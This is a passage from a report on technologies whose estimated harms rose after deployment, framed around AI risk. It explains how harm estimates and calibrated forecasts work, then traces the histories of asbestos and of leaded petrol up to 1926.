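# Technologies whose harms were revised sharply upward after deployment, and what they imply for estimates of AI risk

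## How an estimate of a technology's harm is made and revised

People often adopt a technology widely before anyone knows how much damage it does, and for some technologies the estimate of that damage later rises sharply. In 1984, the US National Research Council expected steady emissions of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, to eventually destroy 2–4% of the ozone layer (Johnston, Kaufman et al., *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*). In May 1985, Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin reported that ozone over Antarctica had already fallen steeply (*Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*). By 1984, the spring ozone layer over their Antarctic station was only about two-thirds as thick as in earlier decades (UKRI, *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*).

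Asbestos and leaded petrol have similar histories. Such cases are relevant to artificial intelligence, another technology that spread while experts still disagreed about its dangers. Whether they are a reason to think present estimates of AI risk are too low depends on how people make and revise such estimates. A harm estimate is a figure or judgement, stated at a given date, of how much damage a technology does or could do. An upward revision is a later, better-supported estimate that is well above the earlier one.

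### The parts of a harm estimate

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) still assesses chemicals using a standard procedure that the US National Academy of Sciences set out in 1983. Assessors first identify the harms a substance can cause, such as lung scarring, cancer or lost IQ points, which are called endpoints. They then work out how the harm grows with the dose, a relation called the dose-response curve, and estimate how many people receive what dose. Finally, they write a judgement of the total risk, including its assumptions and gaps.

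Assessors seldom have good data at the bottom of that curve, where most people's exposure lies, so their estimate depends heavily on whether they think there is a threshold, an exposure level below which no harm occurs. EPA's *Conducting a Human Health Risk Assessment* describes the method for each case. If they think there is one, assessors typically take the highest dose at which a study found no harmful effect and divide it by safety factors, generally ten for the difference between animals and people and another ten for differences among people. Otherwise, they draw a straight line from the low end of the data down to zero, so that every dose carries some risk.

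An invented case shows how the parts combine. A million decorators use a new varnish, and each inhales two units of its vapour. Doctors know of one endpoint, fatal lung scarring, which kills 5 in 100,000 people for each unit inhaled. Ten million neighbours inhale a tenth of a unit each, but assessors believe this is below the threshold and count no deaths among them. Each row of the table changes only one thing.

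| What changes | Calculation | Deaths | Multiple of first estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (first estimate) | 1 million × 2 × 5/100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| Better data give a steeper curve | 1 million × 2 × 7.5/100,000 | 150 | 1.5 |
| There is no threshold | 100 + (10 million × 0.1 × 5/100,000) | 150 | 1.5 |
| Twice as many people use the varnish | 2 million × 2 × 5/100,000 | 200 | 2 |
| The vapour also raises deaths from heart disease by 5% | 100 + (5% of 20,000) | 1,100 | 11 |

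The last row assumes that 20,000 of the million decorators would die of heart disease in the same years anyway. It dwarfs the others because heart disease is common. Fatal scarring is rare, so even a bad error in its curve multiplies a small number, and since doctors have already counted some of those deaths there is a limit to how bad the error can be. Nothing comparable limits an endpoint that nobody has looked for. A 5% rise in a common disease is also hard to see: the cardiologist who treats these patients has no particular reason to ask about varnish. And the parts multiply, so if the number of users doubles as well, the total goes to 2,200. (A new endpoint can of course be trivial. Had the varnish caused a rare skin cancer that killed five people, the total would have gone from 100 to 105.)

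The recognised harms of tobacco grew over time. *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* (2013), a set of slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment, lists lung cancer as the recognised harm in 1951, and many cancers, heart disease and damage to the foetus by 2012. The group known to be at risk also grew to include people around smokers.

So what an estimate leaves out matters a great deal. EPA explains that toxicity research typically covers a limited number of effects. Assessors then base the assessment on the effect that appears at the lowest dose, assuming that preventing it will prevent all the others of concern. This assumption fails if an untested effect starts at an even lower dose. Estimates can also leave out regions. The ozone models that Farman and colleagues criticised described the air at 30° north, and people took the results as global by default.

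In the preface to the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories, the agency's director distinguishes this sort of ignorance from scientific uncertainty. In the varnish example, uncertainty is doubt about whether the figure is really 5 in 100,000, which an error bar around the 100 deaths can express. Ignorance is the missing row for heart disease. An error bar calculated from the scarring data alone doesn't account for that omission, however wide it is.

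### The revision factor and the four dates

The last column of the table gives the revision factor, which is the later estimate divided by the earlier one where both measure the same thing. *New assessments of ozone depletion* (Jacobs, 1980) reported that a National Research Council panel had raised its forecast of eventual ozone loss from 7.5% in 1976 to 16.5%, a factor of 2.2. The 1984 forecast and the Antarctic measurements don't yield a factor, because the forecast was of eventual loss worldwide and the measurements were of seasonal loss over one place. A change of endpoint, such as from poisoned factory workers to lost IQ points, also rules out a factor.

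Four dates record the timing of a revision:

- wide deployment of the technology;
- the first credible warning;
- acceptance of the higher estimate by official or mainstream scientific bodies;
- the first binding restriction.

They need not come in that order, since a government may restrict a product on suspicion, before scientific bodies accept the higher figure.

The date of the first warning is the easiest to misuse, because a warning may identify a danger without estimating its size and may be based on little evidence. The European Environment Agency dates the first clear and credible warning to 1898 for asbestos and 1974 for CFCs, but counting years of neglect from those dates can mislead. The slides from CHE rank standards of evidence from the "scientific suspicion of risk" in a Swedish chemicals law, through the balance of probabilities used in civil courts, to proof beyond reasonable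 doubt. A warning from a lone inspector or a single theoretical paper will usually fall near the bottom of this scale. An accepted estimate is one that other people have checked, often with different data, and that a body with some reputation to lose has endorsed.

Early warnings look more convincing in hindsight because historians know which ones came true. Officials at the time had to distinguish them from false alarms, which are warnings of serious harm that later evidence did not support, and they could not always do so from the text alone. Some of the delay between warning and acceptance was therefore time that researchers needed to find out whether the warning was right. How much of the delay was due to this, rather than to obstruction or inattention, differs from case to case.

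### Observed harm and modelled harm

Some estimates of harm rest on measured damage, and others on calculations of damage that has not happened or has not yet been detected. The makers of CFCs put great weight on this difference. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1 June 1985), a summary of industry-funded research, contrasts the ozone changes "actually occurring" with "hypothetical or calculated" ones. The industry held that any scientific consensus had to rest on convincing measurements, "not theory alone", and that there was time to make them without significant risk to the public.

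That demand is reasonable when harm follows quickly on exposure, but not when latency, the time between exposure and the appearance of the harm, is long. If the varnish takes 25 years to kill and has been on sale for ten, it will have killed no one yet, whatever its dose-response curve looks like, even though a million people have already breathed it in. According to the European Environment Agency, this happened with both asbestos and CFCs, where decades of later damage were already on the way before anyone could have acted to stop further exposure.

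Modelled harm, by contrast, can be overestimated or underestimated, and there is no count to correct the estimate until the harm occurs. Assessors still have to use models. EPA's procedure, for example, includes estimating future exposure to substances that no one has yet released. Nuclear winter, the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war, is a harm known only from models.

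The line between the two is less sharp than the CFC makers implied. The 1,000 extra heart deaths in the varnish example really happened, but no death certificate lists varnish. Researchers would infer the deaths by comparing decorators with similar people who do other work, and that comparison is itself a model. Observation adds a check, which is stronger for a rare disease with one main cause than for a common disease with many.

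### Why a calibrated forecast has no predictable direction

A calibrated forecaster should not expect their own current estimates of harm to rise, even if past estimates have often risen. A forecaster is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, about one in ten of the events they give a 10% chance should occur.

Say that the forecaster now gives a 10% probability that some technology will cause a disaster, and that a study is due next year. There is a 30% chance that the study will move the probability up to 24%, and a 70% chance that it will move it down to 4%. The average of tomorrow's possible probabilities is

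0.30 × 24% + 0.70 × 4% = 7.2% + 2.8% = 10%,

which is today's figure. Counting cases shows why it has to be. Take 1,000 technologies in this position. If 10% is calibrated, 100 of them end in disaster. After the studies come in, 300 stand at 24% and produce 72 disasters, while 700 stand at 4% and produce 28. That makes 100 again. If the average of tomorrow's figures were 13%, then 130 disasters would be on the way, and the forecaster should be saying 13% already.

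This rules out a predictable average change, but the estimate can still be more likely to move in one direction than the other. In the example, a fall is more than twice as likely as a rise, but the rise is bigger. In an essay on how worry about AI should change over time, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a case where a rise is more likely, which he credits to the researcher Katja Grace. A boat is drifting down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and one waterfall in ten is big enough to kill, so the passenger's risk of death is 8%. After one mile there will be a sign if there is no waterfall. There is an 80% chance that the passenger sees no sign, which would raise the risk to 10%, and a 20% chance that the passenger sees one, which would lower it to zero. The passenger will probably become more worried, but only by two percentage points.

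Carlsmith also says that there should never be more than a 1/x chance that a probability will grow x-fold. Someone whose estimate is 1% should see at most a 10% chance that it will ever reach 10%. If they expect it to reach 10%, their current estimate is too low.

Real forecasters break the rule, though not by a large margin. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derive a test for it. They measure the movement in a belief as the squared change in probability, and the remaining uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement equals the expected drop in uncertainty. With the numbers above, uncertainty falls from 0.09 to an average of 0.0816, and the drop of 0.0084 equals the average squared change. Augenblick and Rabin found about 20% too much movement among more than three thousand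 people who gave running probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Too much movement on this measure means that beliefs tend to drift back towards 50%, so a forecaster with this fault who starts at 10% will on average go up. The events were political, so applying the result to toxicologists or engineers is a guess.

Official harm estimates can break the rule simply because many of them are not forecasts in this sense. An agency that counts only the endpoints it regards as proven makes no allowance for those still to be found. Its total is closer to a lower bound, so one should expect it to rise, other things being equal.

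### Medians, means and long tails

The rule applies to probabilities and averages but not to medians, and a published "best guess" is often a median, the value that the truth is equally likely to be above or below. In the varnish example, before anyone suspects heart disease, a careful assessor thinks there is a 90% chance that scarring is the only harm, with 100 deaths, and a 10% chance that an undiscovered endpoint would bring the total to 1,100. The median is 100 deaths, while the mean is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 1,100 = 200.

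If the assessor publishes 100, the figure stays the same nine times in ten, rises elevenfold one time in ten, and never falls. A historian who looked only at the published numbers would see that every revision was upward and suspect bias, even though the assessor's probabilities were correct.

The gap between mean and median grows quickly as the upper tail lengthens. Assessors often use a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve, for estimates that might be off by large multiples. Its mean is the median times e^(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. If an assessor is 90% sure that the true harm is within a factor of ten of the best guess (the median), the mean is about 2.7 times the median. If the range is a factor of a hundred, the mean is about 50 times the median. So when people understand a harm badly, most of the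 expected damage can come from outcomes far worse than the best guess.

### How the five cases were chosen

The cases in this report are asbestos, leaded petrol, CFCs, nuclear weapons and social media. They were chosen because their harm estimates rose or, for social media, because some researchers argue for a rise that others dispute. Cases chosen this way cannot show how often estimates rise. Someone who looked back at the 1,000 technologies at 10% and collected only the 300 that moved to 24% would find every early estimate too low by a factor of 2.4, even though the forecaster had done nothing wrong. Much of the literature on early warnings selects cases in a similar way. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the sequel to its 2001 volume, acknowledges in its introduction that most of the cases in both volumes are "false negatives", in which warnings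 existed and nobody took preventive action.

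## Asbestos: from lung scarring to cancer

Asbestos is the commercial name for several silicate minerals that split into fine, flexible fibres. The main ones are chrysotile (white asbestos), amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue). The fibres withstand fire and acid, insulate against heat and electricity, and are soft enough to spin and weave like cotton. Mining of chrysotile began at Thetford, Canada, in 1879, and within 20 years manufacturers had developed more than 100 products (Gee and Greenberg, *Asbestos*, in the European Environment Agency's 2001 collection). By the early 1960s asbestos had over 3,000 uses, and the world was consuming 2.5 million tons a year. According to Scientific American's *Asbestos Revisited* (1997), the later problem grew so large because the material had seemed so good.

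When people breathe in asbestos dust, some fibres lodge deep in the lung, where the cells that clear away dust can't engulf the longest ones. Scar tissue grows around the fibres, a condition called asbestosis. Merewether and Price (1930), in *Report on Effects of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs and Dust Suppression*, compared the growth to a spider's web that gradually strangles the working tissue. A healthy lung has so much spare capacity that the worker notices nothing until most of it has gone. The fibres can also cause lung cancer. Some move to the pleura, the lining of the lung and chest, where they can cause mesothelioma, a cancer that is very rare without asbestos exposure and usually kills within a year. Researchers recognised scarring, lung cancer and mesothelioma in that order, over about 60 years.

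### Scarring

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, listed asbestos work among four dusty trades that plainly endangered health. She cited lung injuries that doctors had attributed to the work. A government medical inspector had examined the dust under a microscope and seen sharp, glass-like particles. Deane gave no figure for the risk. She wrote that only comparative death statistics would be convincing proof, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to collect them for any one factory.

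Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, described one case to a government committee on industrial diseases in 1906. His patient, a 33-year-old man, had worked with asbestos for 14 years, ten of them in the carding room, where machines comb out the fibres. The man had told Murray that ten people were working in that room when he started there and that he was the only one still alive. Murray said he had only the patient's word for this, and nobody checked it. He also told the committee that factories were now taking considerable trouble to keep the dust down. The committee left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. That year, a French factory inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

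Two more decades passed before anyone counted cases properly. *Too little too late*, the historian Peter Bartrip's study of the British regulations, says one reason was that medical research on dust had concentrated on free silica, the cause of silicosis. The silica in asbestos is chemically bound to metals, so there was no strong reason to expect the same disease. A Factory Department survey in 1910–11 had not found a serious hazard either. But by 1918 insurers in the United States and Canada were already refusing to cover asbestos workers, and the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* points out that the techniques for monitoring workers' health were well within reach at the time.

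By early 1928 the Factory Department knew of only two deaths that experts had linked to asbestos dust. Then doctors found severe lung scarring in another asbestos worker and ruled out the other usual causes. The department sent Merewether, a doctor, and Price, an engineer, to find out whether the case was isolated. They estimated that 2,200 people in Britain worked every day in nearly pure asbestos dust, and they reported results for 363 of them. Merewether took detailed work histories, examined chests and X-rayed about a third of the group. He had no outside comparison group, so he mainly compared workers with different lengths of service.

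| Years in asbestos work | Workers examined | Definite scarring | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 89 | 0 | 0% |
| 5–9 | 141 | 36 | 26% |
| 10–14 | 84 | 27 | 32% |
| 15–19 | 28 | 15 | 54% |
| 20 or more | 21 | 17 | 81% |
| All | 363 | 95 | 26% |

Gee and Greenberg give 66% for workers with 20 years or more, which doesn't match the original table. Merewether deliberately picked long-serving workers, so 26% was too high for the trade as a whole. Correcting for this lowers the share to a little under one in eight. But all but one of the people he examined were at work that day, so he saw almost nobody whom the disease had already forced out of work.

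In 1931 the British government introduced the world's first asbestos regulations, which dealt with dust, medical checks and compensation. Merewether and Price expected lung scarring to disappear almost completely as factories perfected their dust control. But the regulations covered only parts of the manufacturing process, and inspectors brought just two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. The rules also didn't protect the people who installed asbestos in ships and buildings or later removed it.

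### Lung cancer

Doctors began reporting lung cancers in people with asbestosis in the mid-1930s, and Germany was the first country to act on these reports. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* recounts that Nordmann and Sorge suggested in 1938 that about 12% of asbestosis patients might develop lung cancer, and that the German government began to compensate workers who had both diseases in 1943. Sceptics elsewhere reasonably objected that pathologists are more likely to examine the bodies of people who died in complicated or unusual ways, so a high rate of cancer at autopsy might only reflect which bodies they had examined.

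In 1953 Turner Brothers Asbestos, a manufacturer in Rochdale, asked Richard Doll, an epidemiologist known for his work on smoking, to count the deaths in a whole group of workers and compare them with the number expected. Doll followed 113 men who had spent 20 years or more in jobs that could have exposed them to asbestos dust. Based on the death rates for all men, he expected 15.4 deaths, but he found 39. Eleven were from lung cancer, against 0.8 expected, and all 11 men also had asbestosis. The group was small, but chance is not a plausible explanation for a difference of that size.

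After Doll's 1955 paper, the British government took another 30 years to accept lung cancer from asbestos as grounds for compensation, and then only for people who also had asbestosis. Smoking was part of the reason, since by then it was causing so much lung cancer that the asbestos cases were hard to pick out. Their effects on risk also multiply. In American research from 1979, cited by Gee and Greenberg, asbestos alone raised the risk fivefold, smoking alone tenfold, and the two together more than fiftyfold.

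### Mesothelioma

*Diffuse Pleural Mesothelioma and Asbestos Exposure in the North Western Cape Province* (Wagner, Sleggs and Marchand, 1960) greatly enlarged the group known to be at risk. Sleggs, a doctor in Kimberley, South Africa, had become worried by the number of patients with mesothelioma. They included housewives, cattle herders, an insurance agent and an accountant, none of whom worked in the asbestos mines. The researchers traced where each patient had lived and worked. Of 33 people with mesothelioma, 28 had some connection with the crocidolite fields west of Kimberley, four had handled asbestos in industry, and only one had no known exposure. The accountant had left the mining district at seven and died at 35. Several of the others had played on the waste dumps as children.

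This was a series of cases, with no formal control group. The closest thing to one was a set of 10,000 lungs that pathologists in Johannesburg had examined over five years without finding a mesothelioma outside the series. Wagner and colleagues called the pathological evidence inconclusive because they had found signs of asbestos in only eight of the 33 patients. They had no lung tissue to examine for most of the others. The four industrial cases made some other local cause less likely, since those men had probably never been near the Cape mines.

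Newhouse and Thompson (1965) identified a second set of cases in London, using hospital records going back 50 years. More than half of the 76 patients with mesothelioma had worked with asbestos or lived with someone who did. A third of the rest had lived within half a mile of an asbestos factory.

*Asbestos Exposure and Neoplasia* (Selikoff, Churg and Hammond, 1964) did most to settle the matter. It studied people who used asbestos products, tracing all 632 men who were on the rolls of two insulation workers' unions in New York and Newark at the end of 1942 until the end of 1962. Their exposure was fairly light and intermittent, often to materials that were only 2–20% asbestos. At the death rates of white American men of the same ages, 6.6 of them would have died of cancer of the lung or pleura, but 45 did. Four of the group's deaths were from mesothelioma. Cancers of the stomach, colon and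 rectum were also about three times as common as expected, while other cancers were not raised (21 against 20.5 expected).

Selikoff and colleagues did not know how much the dead men had smoked, so they calculated the worst case, in which every man had smoked a pack or more a day. Lung cancer would then have been about 3.4 times as common as in the general population, but it was actually 6.8 times as common.

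### How latency hid the cancers

Lung cancer typically appears 20–25 years after a worker first breathes asbestos dust, and mesothelioma about 40 years after. An invented example shows how such delays affect an estimate. A trade hires 1,000 new workers a year from the start of 1900. One in ten of them dies of cancer exactly 30 years after starting work, and nobody dies of anything else.

By the end of 1929, the trade has hired 30,000 people. The cancer has not killed any of them yet, but it will kill 3,000. By the end of 1934, 500 of the 35,000 people hired so far have died of it, an apparent risk of 1.4%. The true risk is 10%, about seven times as high. A researcher can find the true risk by counting only the 5,000 people who started at least 30 years ago, since all 500 deaths are among them. If the government bans the material then, another 3,000 people will still die over the next 30 years.

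Scarring can further hide the cancer by killing workers before it develops. Suppose scarring kills 400 of every 1,000 recruits within 15 years. The other 600 live long enough to be at risk of the cancer, which kills 60 of them. If the factories then clean their air and scarring kills only 100, 900 recruits live long enough to be at risk. Even if the cleaner air also lowers their cancer risk from 10% to 7.5%, cancer deaths rise from 60 to about 68.

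In Britain, many asbestos workers probably died of asbestosis before a cancer had time to appear. Kennaway and Kennaway reported in *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung* that the 75 people who died of asbestosis in England and Wales between 1939 and 1944 had worked in the trade for an average of 15 years. The average was 34 years for people who died of silicosis, a related disease that had been known for longer.

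Selikoff's figures show another trap, which is that people who are fit enough to work are healthier than average to begin with.

| Period | All deaths | Expected | Lung and pleural cancer deaths | Expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943–47 | 28 | 39.7 | 6 | 0.8 |
| 1948–52 | 54 | 50.8 | 8 | 1.4 |
| 1953–57 | 85 | 56.6 | 13 | 2.0 |
| 1958–62 | 88 | 54.4 | 18 | 2.4 |

The men on the list had all been in work in 1942, which left out the sick and disabled. That advantage took several years to wear off, so total deaths in the first five years, taken alone, would have made lagging pipes look beneficial to health.

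Studies of current workers have the same fault, but worse, because they keep leaving out people who fall ill. Deane described it in 1898, when she wrote that every unhealthy trade has long-serving workers who seem to thrive. Gee, who visited British asbestos plants in the 1980s as a union safety adviser, encountered it again as the "pensioners' party fallacy", in which workers pointed to the retired colleagues who came to the party each year in good health and overlooked those who had died.

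Each generation of officials also had a new reason for optimism, because dust levels were generally falling and latency meant that nobody could yet know the effects of the new levels. A 1965 update of Doll's Rochdale study suggested that the danger to life had possibly gone altogether, but that nobody could yet say so with confidence. Longer follow-up then showed more lung cancers than expected among men who had started work after 1933, in the supposedly safe conditions.

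### What the companies knew

Much of what historians know about the companies comes from documents that surfaced in American lawsuits. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, draws on the archive of Turner & Newall, the group that owned the Rochdale factory. He severely criticizes the industry and Doll, but bases many of his charges on the company's own letters and memos.

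The firm tried to stop Doll from publishing in 1955. He published anyway, but revised his drafts to suggest that dust control had removed the cancer risk, and some historians think he did this under pressure. In 1965 a company medical officer, Bill Kerns, resigned, "appalled" by the dust and unable to get permission to publish mesothelioma cases. Another company doctor, Hilton Lewinsohn, told Selikoff in 1971 about several mesotheliomas at Rochdale that were missing from the published studies. In the 1970s the company got Doll and his colleague Julian Peto to agree to publish only with its approval. It later gave £50,000 to the Oxford college that Doll had headed. He testified that the gift had nothing to do with him.

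American companies also had early doubts. *Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos Dust on the Lungs*, by Lanza, McConnell and Fehnel, reports that industry representatives asked the Metropolitan Life insurance company in 1929 whether the dust was a hazard in their plants. By about 1949, according to Gee and Greenberg, the industry had two unpublished American reports of extra respiratory cancers in mice.

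Secrecy explains only part of the delay, since the German government had acted in 1943 on evidence that was largely in print. The companies made it harder to establish how many people were getting cancer, which only their records could show for factory workers. After a manufacturer refused Selikoff access to its records, he used union records instead.

### Limits on dust

The 1931 regulations set no numerical limit on fibres in the air. In 1969 Britain introduced a limit of 2 fibres per millilitre. A worker who breathes ten cubic metres of such air in a shift takes in 20 million fibres. A committee of the British Occupational Hygiene Society, mostly industry doctors and scientists, had derived the limit from Rochdale data. They meant it to keep the risk of asbestosis to about 1% over a working life and made no estimate for cancer. In the late 1970s Peto concluded that about one worker in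 ten would get asbestosis at that level, roughly ten times the committee's figure for the same disease.

Peto thought that average dust levels after 1931 had never exceeded 15 fibres per millilitre, but the company insisted they had been much higher. If they had been, the known deaths came from larger doses, so each fibre was less dangerous and the current limit looked safer. Nobody could settle the argument, because there were no reliable measurements from before the 1960s.

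| Date | Jurisdiction | Limit (fibres per millilitre) |
|---|---|---|
| 1969 | Britain | 2 |
| 1971 | United States | 12, cut to 5 within the year |
| 1976 | United States | 2 |
| 1979 (recommended) | Britain | 1 for white, 0.5 for brown |
| 1984 | Britain | 0.5 for white, 0.2 for brown |
| 1986 | United States | 0.2 |
| 1994 | United States | 0.1 |
| December 2025 | European Union | 0.01 |

The British government did not act on the 1979 recommendations until July 1982, when a television documentary followed the last months of Alice Jefferson, a 47-year-old woman with mesothelioma who had worked in an asbestos factory for a few months. Within days of the broadcast, the government announced that it would lower the limit.

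### Forecasts of deaths

In 1982 the epidemiologist Richard Peto, Julian's brother, forecast 50,000 British deaths from asbestos over the next 30 years. Campaigners thought this far too low. Nancy Tait, whose husband had died of mesothelioma, forecast 75,000. David Gee, who later co-wrote the European Environment Agency's chapter, forecast about 70,000. They argued that the official figures relied on data from factories, while the disease was appearing elsewhere. Tait had helped to profile 27 mesothelioma patients at an East London hospital, and none reported working for an asbestos manufacturer. Many were plumbers, joiners, carpenters or dockers. Julian Peto privately called her information too "biased and selected" to show the size of the risk.

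Doll and Julian Peto suggested in 1985 that asbestos in buildings was causing at most one death a year through indirect exposure. Ten years later Peto and colleagues found that a quarter of mesothelioma deaths across the country were among building and maintenance workers, and forecast that deaths among men would peak at about 3,000 a year around 2020. Peto later called the focus on factories a "stupid mistake". Tweedale puts the new projections at three or four times the 1982 figure or more. The forecasts covered different diseases and periods, so this ratio isn't a proper revision factor, but the estimates clearly rose.

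The 1995 forecast then proved too high. Men's deaths from mesothelioma in Britain levelled off at a little over 2,000 a year in the 2010s, about a third below the forecast peak, according to the Health and Safety Executive. The forecast had projected how fast each generation's death rate would climb with age, which left a lot of room for error for generations who were still young. By 2005 government statisticians, working with Peto, had lowered the expected peak to between 1,950 and 2,450 deaths a year.

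Worldwide estimates are much less certain. The World Health Organization attributed 107,000 deaths in 2004 to asbestos at work, and more recently has put the annual figure at over 200,000. Most of the difference is in lung cancer. A lung tumour from asbestos looks like one from smoking, so researchers infer how many lung cancers asbestos caused, either from the number of people who worked with it or from the number of mesotheliomas. The two methods give very different answers. Many poorer countries also diagnose few mesotheliomas, so the second method is less reliable where asbestos use has continued longest.

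### Is chrysotile much less dangerous?

Chrysotile, or white asbestos, accounts for the great majority of asbestos ever used, and its defenders say that the blue and brown kinds did most of the damage. For mesothelioma they have a good case. Almost all of Wagner's patients had links to blue asbestos, and chrysotile fibres break down in the lung much faster than the others. Hodgson and Darnton, who reviewed the studies of asbestos workers in 2000, estimated that the risk of mesothelioma for a given exposure was about 100 times as high for brown asbestos as for white, and 500 times as high for blue.

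Rochdale was harder to interpret, because mesotheliomas had occurred in a factory that worked almost entirely with chrysotile. When the disease first became news in the early 1960s, Turner Brothers had blamed blue asbestos and denied using it. Once Peto began to suspect chrysotile, the company found evidence that it had used some blue asbestos. Most workers have breathed more than one kind of asbestos, so it is hard to isolate the effect of each.

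The gap between kinds of asbestos is smaller for the other diseases. Merewether and Price found no sign that any one kind caused more scarring than another. For lung cancer, Hodgson and Darnton estimated a ten- to fiftyfold difference, though other reviewers think it is smaller. *Cancer Mortality in Chinese Chrysotile Asbestos Miners* covers 1,539 men from 1981 to 2006. Of the 428 who died, 56 had lung cancer and at least 29 had asbestosis. About 85% had smoked, so the number of lung cancers alone doesn't show how many asbestos caused. Exposure was also very heavy. A typical miner had breathed in as much asbestos as someone who worked for 29 years at the old British limit of 2 fibres per millilitre.

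By 1986 the International Agency for Research on Cancer had concluded that all three kinds of asbestos cause cancer, with no known safe level. Some kinds may still be much more potent than others. Peto said in 2005 that industrial exposure to chrysotile carried "really little risk", but he has also opposed its use in developing countries because they are unlikely to handle it safely. The case for a ban depends less on exactly how much the kinds differ than on whether builders and mechanics will ever work under the conditions that the low estimates assume.

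### Bans

France banned asbestos in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the European Union required its members to ban it by 2005. Canada, then a large exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost. The 2001 appeal ruling held that nobody had shown "controlled use" to be effective. About 70 countries now have bans, but Russia, China and Kazakhstan still mine chrysotile, and India imports a lot of it.

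The United States took much longer. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a federal appeals court threw out most of the rule two years later. In March 2024 the agency banned the remaining uses of chrysotile asbestos, giving some chlorine plants up to 12 years to convert. Industry groups sued, and in June 2025 the agency told the court it would reconsider the ban. It dropped that plan in July, which left the rule in place while the lawsuit continued.

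### The four dates

| | Scarring | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Wide deployment | about 1900 | about 1900 |
| First credible warning | 1898 | 1935 (lung cancer); 1960 (mesothelioma) |
| Acceptance | 1930 | 1943 in Germany, 1955–64 in Britain and the United States (lung cancer); 1964 (mesothelioma) |
| First binding restriction | 1931 | 1972 in the United States, 1980s in Britain |

Some of these dates are judgements. Deane's warning in 1898 was credible but gave no numbers, and someone who wanted a count of cases would start with Merewether and Price instead. For cancer, the last row gives the first limits that took the disease into account, which excludes the British limit of 1969. Whichever dates are used, most of the exposure came after the government had accepted that asbestos dust was dangerous. In the early 1930s, just after the first regulations, world use was only about 500,000 tons a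 year, a fifth of what it would be when Selikoff published.

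## Leaded petrol: from factory poisoning to lost IQ and heart disease

Lead, unlike asbestos, was well known as a poison long before it was added to petrol. Roman writers described its effects on the mind, and by the 1920s doctors had a long record of lead poisoning among printers, painters and smelter workers. They disagreed about whether the much smaller amounts in car exhaust could harm people in the street. In 1926 an expert committee found no good reason to ban leaded petrol. Researchers later found that lead lowers the intelligence of children who seem healthy, and some now attribute millions of adult deaths a year to it, though that number is disputed.

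### Why companies put lead in petrol

In a petrol engine, a piston compresses a mixture of fuel and air before a spark ignites it. Higher compression gets more power out of each litre, but it can also make part of the mixture explode by itself, causing a rattle known as knock. In December 1921 a General Motors team under Thomas Midgley, who later invented CFCs, found that adding a few grams of tetraethyl lead, a penny's worth, to a gallon of petrol stopped the knock.

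*ETHYL* (Kovarik, 2005), a history that draws on company papers, shows that ethanol worked just as well as lead when it made up 10–20% of the fuel, and that about two dozen countries already used such blends. In 1921 Midgley drove to an engineers' meeting in a car running on a 30% alcohol blend and praised the fuel to his audience, according to *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (Needleman and Gee), a chapter in the European Environment Agency's 2013 collection. But in 1923 he calculated that lead could earn about $36 million a year, and by 1925 he was telling chemists that no other known material would do the job.

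Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. General Motors, DuPont and Standard Oil set up the Ethyl Corporation to make the additive, and kept the word "lead" out of its name and advertising. When the US Public Health Service asked about the danger to the public, Midgley replied that the company had given it very serious thought, "although no actual experimental data has been taken".

### The deaths of 1924 and the one-day conference

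In October 1924, workers making tetraethyl lead at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey began to hallucinate, and some became so violent that they had to be put in straitjackets. Five died within a week, and another 35 had severe symptoms. Workers had already died at a General Motors laboratory in Ohio and at a DuPont plant that its staff called the "house of butterflies" because workers there hallucinated insects. Historians' counts of deaths at the three sites range from about 11 to 19. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey banned sales of leaded petrol.

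These deaths proved that the concentrated additive could kill the people who made it. The companies pointed out that petrol contained very little of it, so the deaths were weak evidence of a risk to motorists. The companies' own evidence was weak too. General Motors had paid the US Bureau of Mines to expose animals to exhaust, on terms that let the Ethyl Corporation approve the reports. The bureau concluded that the danger was remote. Alice Hamilton, a Harvard doctor and the country's leading authority on lead, objected that the cages had been so well ventilated that lead dust never built up.

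Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist who studied exhaust gases, had refused to work for General Motors because he wanted more freedom to investigate. He predicted that lead poisoning would come on so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. He was right, but he also told newspapers, wrongly, that a car with engine trouble on Fifth Avenue could give off enough gas to cause poisoning and mania among people nearby. An official who waited for such an incident would have concluded that Henderson was an alarmist.

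The Surgeon General held a conference on leaded petrol in Washington on 20 May 1925. (Needleman and Gee give 24 May, but the New York Times reported it on the 21st.) Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Emery Hayhurst, an Ohio health official and a paid consultant to the company, argued that 27 months of sales would have revealed any poisoning. David Edsall, the dean of Harvard Medical School, thought that only a long and careful study could show the product to be safe. Haven Emerson of Columbia University added that counting deaths would miss people disabled by lead.

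The meeting lasted less than seven hours. The company suspended sales while a committee of medical experts investigated. The committee had about seven months and relied on a study of 252 drivers, garage workers and factory workers. Some had damaged red blood cells, but none had obvious lead poisoning. In January 1926 the committee reported that there were "no good grounds" for a ban at present.

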